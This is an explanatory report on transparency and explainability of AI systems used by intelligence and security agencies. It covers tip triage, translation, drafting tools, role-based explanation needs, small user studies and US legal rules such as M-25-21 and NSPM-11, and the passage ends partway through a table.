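# Transparency and explanation in AI systems for intelligence and security decisions, and when they are not required

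## What transparency and explanation mean in intelligence and security work

Intelligence and security agencies collect far more material than their staff can read. They use AI systems to sort it, translate it, match it against records and, lately, write about it. Officers open inquiries, border guards stop travellers and commanders order strikes based on the results. A system is transparent to the extent that someone can learn what it is, what data and methods it uses and how well it performs. It is explainable to the extent that a person can get usable reasons from it for a particular result. A system may have either property without the other.

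The worry behind both transparency and explanation is the "black box", a model whose workings no person can follow. Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, called reliance on black boxes for predictions and decisions "potentially disastrous". This warning came partly from inside government, since three of the five worked for the US Air Force, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Whether the warning holds for a given system depends a good deal on what the system does.

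### What AI does in this work

Triage means ordering material so that people see the most pressing items first. The FBI told The Washington Times (2024) that it receives an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day, which its Threat Intake Processing System scores. The Department of Justice's public inventory of AI uses describes the score as the probability that a tip has "lead value". The system computes it from the text of an electronic tip or a short synopsis of a call. According to another edition of the inventory, the highest-scoring tips go to the front of the queue for human review. A scoring mistake would therefore not delete a tip, but it could leave a real threat waiting behind lesser ones. FedScoop has reported on documents that mention mistakes the system can make. The FBI has also run language models over tips that people have already reviewed, to catch what they missed,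 and a poor model used this way mostly wastes time.

The best-known case in translation is the Human Language Technology program of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief credits the program with automated speaker identification and translation across more than 90 languages, so that analysts can pick out the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. Machine translation has improved a great deal since Blasch and colleagues warned that its mistakes were common. It is still fair to ask, as they did, whether a translated quotation carries what the speaker meant, since an analyst who does not know the language cannot tell by reading it.

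Identity matching compares a trace of a person, such as a fingerprint or a face, with stored records. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) lists face recognition among the tools that agencies had deployed or were developing. The Jerusalem Post quoted the FBI's director, Kash Patel, as wanting AI to "pop fingerprints immediately" to speed up arrest warrants. Such a search produces a similarity score, not an identification. Unless the agency sets a cut-off, the search returns the closest record even when the person is not in the database. The FBI says that a trained investigator or analyst assesses the output and that "a human being is ultimately accountable for the actions taken, not an AI".

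Linking combines scattered reports and records to show who deals with whom. In Operation Sable Spear, in 2019, the Defense Intelligence Agency used AI to go through unclassified data and identify companies and people involved in trafficking fentanyl from China. Brian Drake, then the agency's director of AI, said this would have been impossible without AI, according to ExecutiveBiz. A link such as a shared address or a payment gives investigators a lead, but it does not establish guilt.

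Drafting assessments is the newest of these uses and the one officials have discussed most in 2026. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech on 9 April that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' platforms. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying "It won't do the thinking for our analysts", but the tools would help to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts against the agency's written standards. Helping to draft a key judgement is rather close to doing the thinking, so Ellis's distinction may be hard to maintain in practice.

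### What is publicly known in 2026

Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of that report differ in how much autonomy they attribute to the AI. Defense One reports him saying only that the agency used AI to generate it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". If a model drafted the report and people then checked it, only Defense One's wording would be accurate. Defense One's account of the speech doesn't give the report's subject or mention any human check, so its milder claim is the safe one to rely on. Semafor reports that the co-workers will be in every CIA analytic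 platform within two years. Ellis also forecast that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

CIA director John Ratcliffe told an industry audience in June that the agency could not wait for "a risk-free approach to emerging technology", because none exists. He added that "only people can decide which path to follow" (prepared text, CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). Other agencies are also adopting AI. ExecutiveBiz reports that all 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a CIA-built system that summarises public material. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) cites reports that the NSA would start setting up an AI mission centre in October.

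Domestic law enforcement's use of AI is somewhat easier to examine. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* counts 315 entries in the Department of Justice's inventory for 2025. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* attributes 50 of the uses to the FBI, more than double its previous number. The department says the list is incomplete because it withholds some information under legal restrictions. Outsiders therefore have to judge these systems from officials' speeches, which are meant to persuade, and from incomplete lists.

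### From raw data to a decision

*AI and Expertise*, by a CIA-published counterintelligence analyst using the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a foreign missile site or sit in on a plot, so they delegate both observation and interpretation to a service that can. AI adds further steps to this delegation.

According to a statement by Patel in the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*, AI tools transcribe calls from people phoning in tips, draft a summary of the threat and scan a database for similar open cases, and every tip receives a lead value. The transcript leaves out the caller's hesitations, and the summary leaves out most of the transcript. If the scoring tool works from that summary, it scores an incomplete account of the call, and the lead value doesn't show that anything was omitted.

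The examiner who takes the tip from the queue acts first. She is the operator, the person who uses a system's output to judge or act, and she can open the transcript if she has time and reason to. Her supervisor has her recommendation and perhaps the score. The decision-maker, here the head of a field office, gets a conclusion and a request for agents. In foreign intelligence the last step is often longer, because the decision-maker is a minister or a general who reads a finished report. Another opinion piece in The Cipher Brief points out that the alternative explanations the analyst considered and the doubts about sources "do not travel with the document". This was already true before AI, but a model's score is one more thing that can be lost as information moves up.

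The neighbour sees only the two agents at his door. If the tip was malicious or the summary was wrong, he has no way to know which. FedScoop quoted a critic of a different system, which the federal firearms bureau uses to pick out "atypical" travel. The critic complained that an algorithm "that nobody understands" can mark anyone as suspicious and bring them to the attention of the police.

### The terms, with one example

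A simple tool might flag some incoming messages as urgent, and an operator would read those first. For example, it might flag the message "He is taking the rifle to the depot tonight."

Transparency about this tool would cover the messages its developers trained it on, the type of model, who built it, and the results of validation. Validation means testing the tool on representative messages with known answers to measure how often and where it fails. Anyone who calls a system transparent needs to say to whom, because an inspector with the right clearance may have the whole file while the public does not know that the tool exists.

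For the rifle message, explainability means that the operator can get reasons for the flag that help her make decisions, such as whether to wake her supervisor.

The easiest way to supply them is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation from input to output. Suppose the tool gives four points for a weapon, three for a time within the next day and two for a place, and flags any message with seven points or more. The rifle message gets 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The operator can redo the sum and see that without the word "tonight" the message would have scored 6 and stayed in the ordinary queue.

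Now suppose the tool is a large neural network, which computes the message's score of 0.93 through many millions of multiplications that nobody can follow. The agency can instead offer a post-hoc explanation, an account of a result that a separate method produces afterward. One such method deletes the words one at a time and reruns the network. If the score drops to 0.90 without "rifle" but to 0.41 without "tonight", the operator learns that the flag depended mostly on the timing.

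A post-hoc explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not report what actually produced the result. If most of the urgent messages in the training data had come through one web form, the network might have learnt to give a high score to anything from that form. A language model asked why the tool flagged the rifle message could well write "the message mentions a weapon and an imminent time". Those are excellent reasons to treat the message as urgent, but they would not be why the tool flagged it, and the tool would also flag a question about parking sent through the same form. One could find the real cause by sending the rifle message through a different form, but not by deleting words from it.

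An explanation can be faithful to how the tool reached its score even when the score is misleading. The points table correctly shows where the 9 points came from even if "he" is a props manager and the depot belongs to a film studio. A faithful explanation can still help the operator notice the mistake, because she can see that the tool counted the word "rifle" and may know something about the depot that wasn't in the tool's data.

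A system can be transparent without being explainable. An agency could give an inspector the network's full specification, training data and validation results, and still neither of them could say why the rifle message scored 0.93. A simpler, real example is the label that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, puts on some of its products. Frank Whitworth, its director at the time, said in Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* that the label tells commanders and the president that what they are looking at "has not been touched by human hands". ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* gives the term for such products as "machine-generated GEOINT". Readers learn something useful about where the product came from, but not the reasons for anything in it.

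A system can also explain its outputs without being transparent. An agency might buy the message tool from a company that doesn't disclose its training data, method or error rates, but the screen highlights the phrases that raised each score. The operator then has reasons for every flag but doesn't know how many urgent messages the tool misses. This tool is probably easier to mistake for a well-understood system than one that is transparent but gives no explanations, because the operator sees reasons all day and may not notice that the error rate is missing.

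### Why security differs from medicine or lending

Much of the thinking about explanation comes from fields where the person affected by a decision can expect to hear the reasons. For example, a US lender who refuses a loan must tell the applicant why. Four features of security work make that practice hard to copy.

Agencies have to protect their sources. If the message tool flagged a message because an informant had named the sender, the true explanation would identify the informant. Less revealing information can also do damage. International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* describes the breach of a system that US analysts used to research public material. None of the material was classified, but experts warned that the analysts' searches alone could show an adversary which governments and military developments the United States was watching.

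Adversaries also adapt. A smuggler who learns that "tonight" adds three points will write "after supper" instead, whereas a tumour does not change shape when a hospital publishes the features its scanner picks up. This is a reason to keep the points table from the public. It is also a reason to show the table to the operator, who can more easily spot a message written to get past the tool if she knows what the tool responds to.

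In intelligence and security work, it is often impossible to find out whether an AI tool's assessment was correct. A lender sees whether a borrower repays, and a biopsy usually settles what a scan left uncertain. But if the tool gives a message a low score and no one follows it up, there may never be an outcome to compare with the score. If agents act and nothing happens, the threat may have been empty or they may have prevented it. Patel has credited the FBI's tip process with stopping a mass shooting at a North Carolina school. That may be true, but no one can observe what would have happened without the tools. This makes the tools harder to validate, because the cases with known answers are mostly the ones somebody chose to pursue.

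Finally, time may be short. Ratcliffe said that the window for capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "was measured in mere minutes". According to an account in The Cipher Brief, AI combined targeting data to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets during the 38-day air campaign against Iran in 2026, or about 340 a day. At that pace, no one reads a page of reasons for each target. Emergency doctors work under similar pressure, and plenty of intelligence analysis takes months, so time pressure is a feature of particular decisions rather than the whole field.

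These features do not justify less explanation in general. Secrecy and adaptation are reasons to withhold explanations from outsiders, but weak reasons to withhold them from an operator with a clearance. Missing outcomes make error rates less trustworthy, which if anything makes the reasons for an individual result more valuable. Only the shortage of time is a direct reason to explain less to the operator, and it does not limit what people can examine beforehand.

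### Where the written standards came from

Intelligence agencies had to face the question of showing their reasons before AI became a concern. In October 2002 the US intelligence community told policymakers in a formal estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived programme. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. The claim about mobile biological laboratories, for instance, relied heavily on one defector to whom American analysts had no direct access. Someone reading the estimate's confident conclusions could not see how little evidence supported some of them.

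That failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004. According to Blasch and colleagues, the Act required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and independent of politics, and that it follows "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". The office set out those standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which it issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. The directive's nine standards cover matters such as describing sources and stating uncertainty. The Cipher Brief traces the idea behind them to Sherman Kent and Richards Heuer, who shaped the CIA's analytic methods in the Cold War and whose approach encouraged analysts to "show their work".

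The standards still have consequences. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products for failing to meet them and for a lack of political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected the products, and internal reviewers under Ellis agreed. Both the board and the reviewers answer to the administration of the day, so even a written standard may not be applied neutrally.

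The directive's drafters had human analysts in mind. In 2019, Blasch and colleagues proposed that agencies hold machine output to the same nine standards. Ellis has since said that CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output.

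## Working out who needs an explanation, and of what

An agency needs to know who will depend on an AI system's results before it decides how much the system should disclose. The first task is to list those people and the question each must be able to answer. Otherwise everyone is likely to get the same explanation, probably the one the developers found easiest to produce.

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, came to a similar view in a 2022 study of how intelligence analysts work with machine learning. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the centre consulted people in the field and found that technical explanations tended to focus on mathematics. It recommended fitting explanations to the reader's expertise, because data scientists,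 analysts and oversight bodies need different ones. It also wanted analysts to help test models and their interfaces. Consultations like these show what explanations people want, but not whether getting them improves their judgement.

### Five roles and their questions

In the previous section, a tool flagged the message "He is taking the rifle to the depot tonight." The analyst who opens it has to decide whether the flag is right and what the tool may have missed. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) argues that analysts should be able to say what kinds of question a tool can address, whether its training data resemble the data at hand, and what its output represents. The analyst can do this without knowing how to build a neural network, but she needs to know that the tool ranks messages by urgency and does not judge whether the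 sender is telling the truth. If the message is a translation from Arabic and the developers trained the tool on English tips, she needs to know that too. She should also know that a score of 0.93 does not mean a 93% chance of an attack.

The senior decision-maker may never see the message. He reads a judgement based partly on it and has to decide how far he can rely on that judgement.

The tester needs to know how often the tool fails and on what kinds of message, which an explanation of a single flag cannot show. Other people ask versions of the same question. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, lists questions that people raised with Dstl's researchers, including "Do we really need AI?" and "How do I know whether this AI is any good?" None of the questions on that informal list is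 about why a system gave a particular result.

An overseer wants to know whether the agency used the tool lawfully and proportionately. *To Know What You Do Not Know* (van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch committee that reviews the country's two intelligence services. In 2022 the committee reported that the duty of care in cable interception had been insufficiently implemented. An inspector reviewing the message tool in the same way would need records of what the screen showed, who saw it and what they did next.

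The person affected, such as the neighbour with two agents at his door, wants to know why they came and how to correct a mistake. Guidance from the Alan Turing Institute lists six types of explanation, covering a decision's rationale, who is responsible for it, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to prioritise these according to the field, the use and the effect on the individual. An agency often cannot give the neighbour the rationale or the data without exposing a source, but it can usually tell him who is responsible and where to complain, whatever else the law entitles him to.

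The table sets out what would be enough for each person. The times are rough and will vary with the case.

| Role | Question | Sufficient answer | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Is this result right, and what did the system not look at? | The features that drove the result, the limits of the search or model, and a way to open the original material | Seconds in a queue; days or weeks for a written assessment |
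| Senior decision-maker | How much weight can this judgement bear? | A plain confidence rating that already allows for the system's errors, and whether independent evidence agrees | Minutes, often just before a meeting |
| Tester | How often does the system fail, and where? | Access to the model, its data and representative cases with known answers | Weeks before use, and again after each major change |
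| Overseer | Was the use lawful and proportionate, and can the agency show it? | Records of the output, the people who saw it, their decisions and their legal authority | Months, usually afterwards |
| Person affected | Why me, and how can I correct a mistake? | The main reason where the agency can disclose it, who is responsible, and someone independent who can check the rest | Usually none before the action; months after it |

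People can only use an explanation if they have time to read it. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says explanations directly affect decisions when people have enough time to review and process them. An analyst with four seconds per message gets little from a page of reasons, though she might get a lot from the same page during training.

A system can satisfy one row of the table but not another. If the message tool highlights "tonight" on the screen but doesn't record the highlight, the analyst gets the explanation she needs, but the overseer does not.

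### Explanation as agreement about what matters

The table does not cover what it takes to explain something to someone. In *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022) argue that two parties reach an explanation together, by agreeing on which features of a situation matter and why. They object to treating an explanation as a recommendation plus a list of the data behind it. Their account grew out of their work for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

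No one attends to every feature of a situation. The features a person picks out make up her "situation model", and Baber and colleagues call her reasons for picking them "relevance". The explainer and the "explainee", who receives the explanation, have different situation models. Explaining brings these models, and the reasons behind them, close enough for the work to continue, though the match is always partial and provisional.

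CREST's *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis* describes three levels of relevance. A cluster is a group of features that typically occur together, a belief gives a reason why they occur together, and a policy justifies the belief and connects it to action.

Baber and colleagues illustrate this with an exercise for intelligence analysts in which boxes travel by yacht and van. Some items of evidence describe the contents as "machine parts" or "electricals", and another mentions shoeboxes of white powder. An analyst who thinks she knows what is going on and wants to convince a colleague would start by pointing to the boxes, the vehicles and the places. Both analysts also need to know that the Angel Warehouse is in Leeds, that a road connects Leeds to Exmouth, and that the sea lies between Exmouth and the French port of Roscoff.

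The boxes, the yacht and the van would be the cluster. The cluster alone proves little, since many honest firms ship boxes. The analyst's belief is that all the boxes hold the same powder and that somebody wrote "electricals" to mislead. Her policy is to ask for forensic reports on the recovered boxes and to search other interviews for mentions of boxes. Baber has stressed this last level elsewhere, arguing that an explanation should cover a decision's consequences as well as how someone reached it.

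AI systems mostly help with features and clusters. Baber and colleagues point out that the models machines build tend to be correlations or measures of similarity, which people can easily mistake for causes. A tool that has learnt that boxes, yachts and vans go together has not learnt why. The analyst has to supply a belief about the reason herself, and she should know that she is doing so.

The framework also lets the colleague challenge an explanation. He can dispute the features, for instance by asking whether two reports really describe the same yacht. He can also dispute their relevance by offering another reading or by asking a "what if" question, such as whether any of this would look suspicious if the boxes had come by ferry. Baber and colleagues thought designers had paid too little attention to such challenges. One lending system they looked at listed every rule an applicant had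 passed or failed, but it was unclear whether the user could change an entry and see what happened.

CREST's *AI and system developers* therefore advises developers to let analysts run "what if" tests where possible. With the message tool, the operator could delete "tonight" and watch the score fall. A chatbot can now answer "what if" questions fluently, but its answer may not match what the scoring model would do unless it reruns that model.

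CREST condenses the framework into five guidelines. Explanations should include relevant causes and relevant features, suit the audience, be interactive and, where necessary, be actionable. Someone following all five to explain the boxes would say that smuggling accounts for the misleading labels and point to the interviews where the descriptions differ. They would leave out the geography if the colleague grew up in Exmouth, give him a chance to argue, and tell him which forensic report to request.

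All of this is sensible, and it explains why a list of highlighted words so often satisfies no one. Its weakness is that people can agree and still be wrong. If the boxes turn out to contain electricals, two analysts who agreed completely have wasted a week. An agency still needs the tester, who compares the system's results with known answers, whether or not anyone found those results convincing.

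### Ten analysts and a search tool

*The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning* (Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, 2023) suggests which information matters most to working analysts. The study's ten participants came from the British police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service, and each had at least three years' full-time experience in a role involving network analysis. They used Pan, a system that takes questions in ordinary language and searches linked records of people, phones, vehicles and organisations.

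In a task based on a real investigation, the analysts had to work out who owned a phone that had exchanged texts with a known criminal's phone. The exchange read "I'll buy the gun." Sessions lasted 45 minutes to an hour. Because of the pandemic, the analysts watched Pan over a video link and told a researcher what to ask it.

All ten could see a graph of the records behind each answer, which explained the results. Only five could also read descriptions of what each search was for and where it stopped, which made the method transparent to them. A search for "connections", for example, returned only the shortest path between two items, and only if it had three links or fewer.

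One analyst with access to the descriptions first assumed that if Pan found no path, no path existed. Ten seconds later, after reading the description, the analyst said, "but it is only looking for three. Oh right," and later allowed for paths that the search had not explored. Analysts without the descriptions could not make this correction, and all of them misunderstood the searches in some way. One assumed that "connections" covered all indirect links and so discounted a key potential suspect.

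The researchers transcribed 371 remarks and sorted them by whether they showed understanding or misunderstanding of the system or the scenario. They then compared the two groups' rates of these remarks per ten minutes. A small p-value means a difference this large would be unlikely if transparency had no effect.

| Measure | Result for analysts with transparency | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the system | Higher | 0.042 |
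| Misunderstanding of the system | Lower | 0.005 |
| Pauses of more than three minutes between questions | Fewer | 0.009 |
| Understanding of the scenario | No significant difference | 0.485 |
| Misunderstanding of the scenario | No significant difference | 0.364 |

The analysts with transparency also settled on a hypothesis faster. But all ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis that the data supported, so the study is stronger evidence that transparency makes analysts faster and better informed than that it improves their conclusions.

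Even that evidence is weaker than the p-values make it look. The tests were one-tailed, and so checked for a difference only in the direction the researchers had predicted. A two-tailed test would roughly double the 0.042, taking it past the usual threshold of 0.05. The whole experiment had at most 14 long pauses, since the 132 questions without one made up over 90% of the total. The study's design also partly produced the result for understanding, because correct remarks about a search's limits counted as understanding and the researchers had shown those limits to only one group. All three researchers had also helped to develop Pan.

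Small studies are hard to avoid here. Dstl found that measuring AI's effect on intelligence analysis was a significant challenge, partly because in the military "there aren't many people free to run controlled tests on". The recorded mistakes are probably more informative than the averages. One analyst nearly lost a suspect because they had not been told that the search stopped at three links. If an agency can tell its analysts only one thing about a search tool, it should probably tell them what the tool does not search.

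### When the reasons cannot travel with the finding

Pan's users could open the records behind an answer, which many analysts cannot do. Van Gerwen and colleagues discuss this problem in a chapter based on existing research rather than a new study of analysts. In their basic case, two analysts each pass a finding to a third but cannot share the sources. The third analyst then has trouble judging how uncertain those sources were, and may not know whether the two findings are independent. If both came from the same informant or the same model, she could count one piece of evidence twice.

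One remedy is to pass on a statement of uncertainty in place of the source. Agencies often use words such as "likely", but the research that van Gerwen and colleagues review shows that people interpret these words differently even when they are defined. Using numbers was generally associated with more accurate predictions, although one study found that it made less experienced analysts overconfident.

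Comparing systems on accuracy alone can also lead to choosing the wrong one, because accuracy may not measure how useful a system is. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe a project that predicted crime in Washington DC with high accuracy but was little use to the police, because its "hot spots" amounted to the whole pedestrian area downtown. Systems with accuracy of around 30% that took uncertainty into account were more useful to officers planning searches for improvised bombs in Iraq.

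People further along the chain may also draw confidence from each other. Van Gerwen and colleagues list a "false sense of validation" among their biases, where people act on less complete information because they believe a human is in the loop. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) reports cases in which a person's trust in an AI system depended on how other people interacted with it. A minister could trust the message tool because the analysts seem comfortable with it, while the analysts assume somebody senior has approved it.

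### What senior decision-makers need to be told

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers, commissioned CETaS to study how analysts should present "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning insights that come wholly or partly from machine learning. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials between June 2023 and January 2024. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials worked through an election security scenario using made-up output from a plausible classifier.

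The officials were much more suspicious of the classifier than they would normally be of an intelligence source. All of them were uncomfortable with a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from evidence they could follow. They generally trusted AI more to detect an event than to identify its cause. They would have let it trigger an investigation, but they would not have taken high-stakes action based on it alone.

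A minority of participants asked for technical detail, such as how the developers had trained the model. Those who understood the subject led the discussion and left the others out of parts of it. One participant admitted knowing so little about AI that "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

Hughes and colleagues caution that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Asking for more assurance also carries no risk in an exercise, where no real threat grows while people wait. The findings are good evidence of what made a small group of officials uneasy in early 2024, but weaker evidence of what officials would insist on in a crisis or want now that many of them use AI every day. Hughes and colleagues expected the demand for assurance to fall as AI became familiar.

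Most of the technical burden would fall on the analyst. One interviewee thought that a report has failed if its reader needs any skill to interpret it. The analyst would receive several measures of the model's errors and reduce them to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. She would combine these into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would influence her choice of terms from the standard British vocabulary for probability and confidence, which the decision-maker already knows.

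Summarising a system's output for a decision-maker is practical, but the analyst can leave out something important. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 social media accounts, and a hostile state runs 20 of them. It flags 30 accounts, 15 of them correctly, and misses the other five that the state runs. It has classified 980 accounts correctly, so its accuracy is 98%, but half of its flags are wrong. A minister deciding whether to accuse a foreign government on the basis of one flagged account needs to know how often the flags are wrong, and the accuracy figure would badly mislead him. The analyst therefore has to know what the decision is before she summarises the output.

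Hughes and colleagues think some uses of AI don't need a label. Mentioning a tool that only helped to corroborate a source could distract the reader, but the analyst has a much stronger reason to disclose the use of AI if an error in its output could invalidate the conclusion. Participants generally agreed that most finished reports need only state that AI played a part. That seems too little for a judgement that couldn't be supported without the AI, and the officials in the exercise evidently wanted more.

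The study ends with six recommendations:

- The office that sets British analytic standards should write guidance on how to word AI-related uncertainty and when to disclose the use of AI.
- Assessments should present technical information in layers, with a plain main text and more detail on request.
- The government's academy for intelligence assessment should work out what training analysts need.
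- Decision-makers and their staff should have access to basic training on AI and on how agencies check it.
- Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI-enriched intelligence.
- The government should set up a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in analysis, which it lacked at the time.

Ellison wrote in June 2026 that many analysts still lack the conceptual understanding to judge what AI tools are doing, and he thinks much remains to be done on training. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, since he draws mainly on three earlier publications, from 2019, 2022 and 2024, and did not survey analysts himself. The CIA's experiments with evaluating and citing AI output relate to the same problem as the first recommendation.

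### Why more detail does not serve everyone

The Pan study supports telling analysts about a tool's limits, but it provides little evidence for giving everyone the full specification instead of working out who needs what. Analysts with more information worked faster, which Hepenstal and colleagues present as a challenge to researchers who fear that transparency overloads people. But the extra information consisted of short descriptions that bore directly on the analysts' next question. Hepenstal and colleagues had also limited Pan to ten functions to avoid overwhelming anyone.

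Even full disclosure may not answer the question. The UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024), on decisions by teams of humans and machines, warns that access to a system's source code may not let users predict its outputs. Source code is useful to a tester, at least in combination with tests, but not to the analyst reading the rifle message.

Detail can also do harm. Hughes and colleagues heard that decision-makers given a lot of information about one tool may give it too much weight and discard other sources. More detail also doesn't help people who can't understand it. Hughes and colleagues recall evidence to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had struggled to understand key terms, statistics and graphs.

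Layered explanations meet most of these needs. Everyone gets a short account in plain language, and those who want more can open a technical annex or call an expert. This suits people with different amounts of time as well as different knowledge. It also works when some information is secret, because an agency can restrict the more detailed layers to people with the right clearance, provided that the overseer can read every layer and check that the plain version is a fair summary.

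The weak point of a layered explanation is that readers must ask for the details. The official who felt too ignorant to decide is also the one least likely to ask for an annex, and an analyst who wrongly believes that a search covered everything has no reason to look up its limits. Anything that could change the decision therefore belongs in the top layer, even if it is technical. For the rifle message, the supervisor might read that an automated tool flagged it mainly because of the word "tonight", that four in ten such flags were false alarms in tests, and that nobody has yet identified the sender. The training data and full test results can go in the annex.

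## Finding which rules require transparency and which exempt security uses

The law may entitle people to much less information than they need. A supervisor reading the rifle message ought to know that four in ten such flags are false alarms, but the law might not require the agency to measure that rate. Legal duties depend mostly on who runs the tool and for what purpose, so two offices in one department can run identical software under different rules.

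### Exclusion, exemption from publication and waiver

Officials often call a system "exempt" without saying what it is exempt from. They may mean that a law excludes it altogether. If a law excludes the message tool, that law does not require the agency to test the tool, record its results or hear complaints about it.

An exemption from publication is much narrower. The agency must still test the tool, keep records and show them to authorised inspectors, but it can withhold the records from the public.

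With a waiver, an official lifts a particular duty from a particular system. During a sudden threat, for example, the official might let the message tool run for six months before its tests are complete. A waiver should be documented with a name, a reason and an end date, and an overseer can ask to see the document.

The most serious mistake is to treat an exemption from publication as an exclusion from the rules altogether, because the agency may then stop testing when the law only allowed it to stop publishing. An agency can also avoid duties without an exemption, exclusion or waiver, by deciding that a system falls below the threshold at which the duties begin. That decision deserves as much scrutiny as a waiver, and in the United States it has probably mattered more.

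Anyone checking a system should therefore write down its user and purpose, find the laws that cover that purpose, and record each form of relief with the clause that grants it. Finally, they should look for duties outside the AI rules. A US investigator, for example, may have to disclose AI inputs and outputs to a defendant whatever the AI rules require. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says*, Peter Hatch, an intelligence official at the agency, says his staff have to validate every step for this reason. He contrasts them with border officers, who have special powers that don't require probable cause.

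### How US civilian rules treat national security systems

The main US rules for civilian agencies are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for the federal government. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. They have further duties for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

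FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* lists the requirements for high-impact uses: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, training, fail-safes, an appeal process and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply by 3 April 2026. The list does not separately require agencies to explain individual results, although running a fair appeal is hard without giving some reason for the decision.

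M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. Federal law defines such systems mainly by function. They include those used for intelligence activities, code-making and code-breaking related to national security, military command and weapons, as well as those that handle classified information. The definition excludes routine administrative software such as payroll, even when it supports a military or intelligence mission. M-25-21 also exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses in the public inventory, so an unclassified tool at one of them may be missing from the inventory even if it is not a national security system.

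M-25-21 allows waivers for the systems it does cover. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a specific use after a written risk assessment, if compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB. Limited pilot projects can also proceed without the minimum practices.

A department's own rules may cover systems that M-25-21 leaves out. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive covers the department's intelligence elements and national security systems. The directive forbids relying solely on AI output for an arrest or a search. It does not count translation or transcription as such reliance, although an arrest could easily depend on one mistranslated word.

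A revision that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its list of prohibited uses. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons, and the waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the department can exempt itself from its own rules without independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date.

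For a civilian system, the condition about government-wide policy prevents the officer from using a departmental waiver to override M-25-21. The condition gives much less protection for a national security system, because M-25-21 does not apply to it.

### What NSPM-11 requires

Until June 2026, national security systems had their own government-wide rules under National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) required any use of AI to respect democratic values, including transparency, privacy, safety and civil liberties. A companion framework prohibited some uses and set minimum practices for high-impact ones.

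President Trump replaced NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that it has four properties:

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | What it could mean for the message tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It catches urgent messages of the kind it was built for |
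| Robust | Maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | It still works on slang or poor translations |
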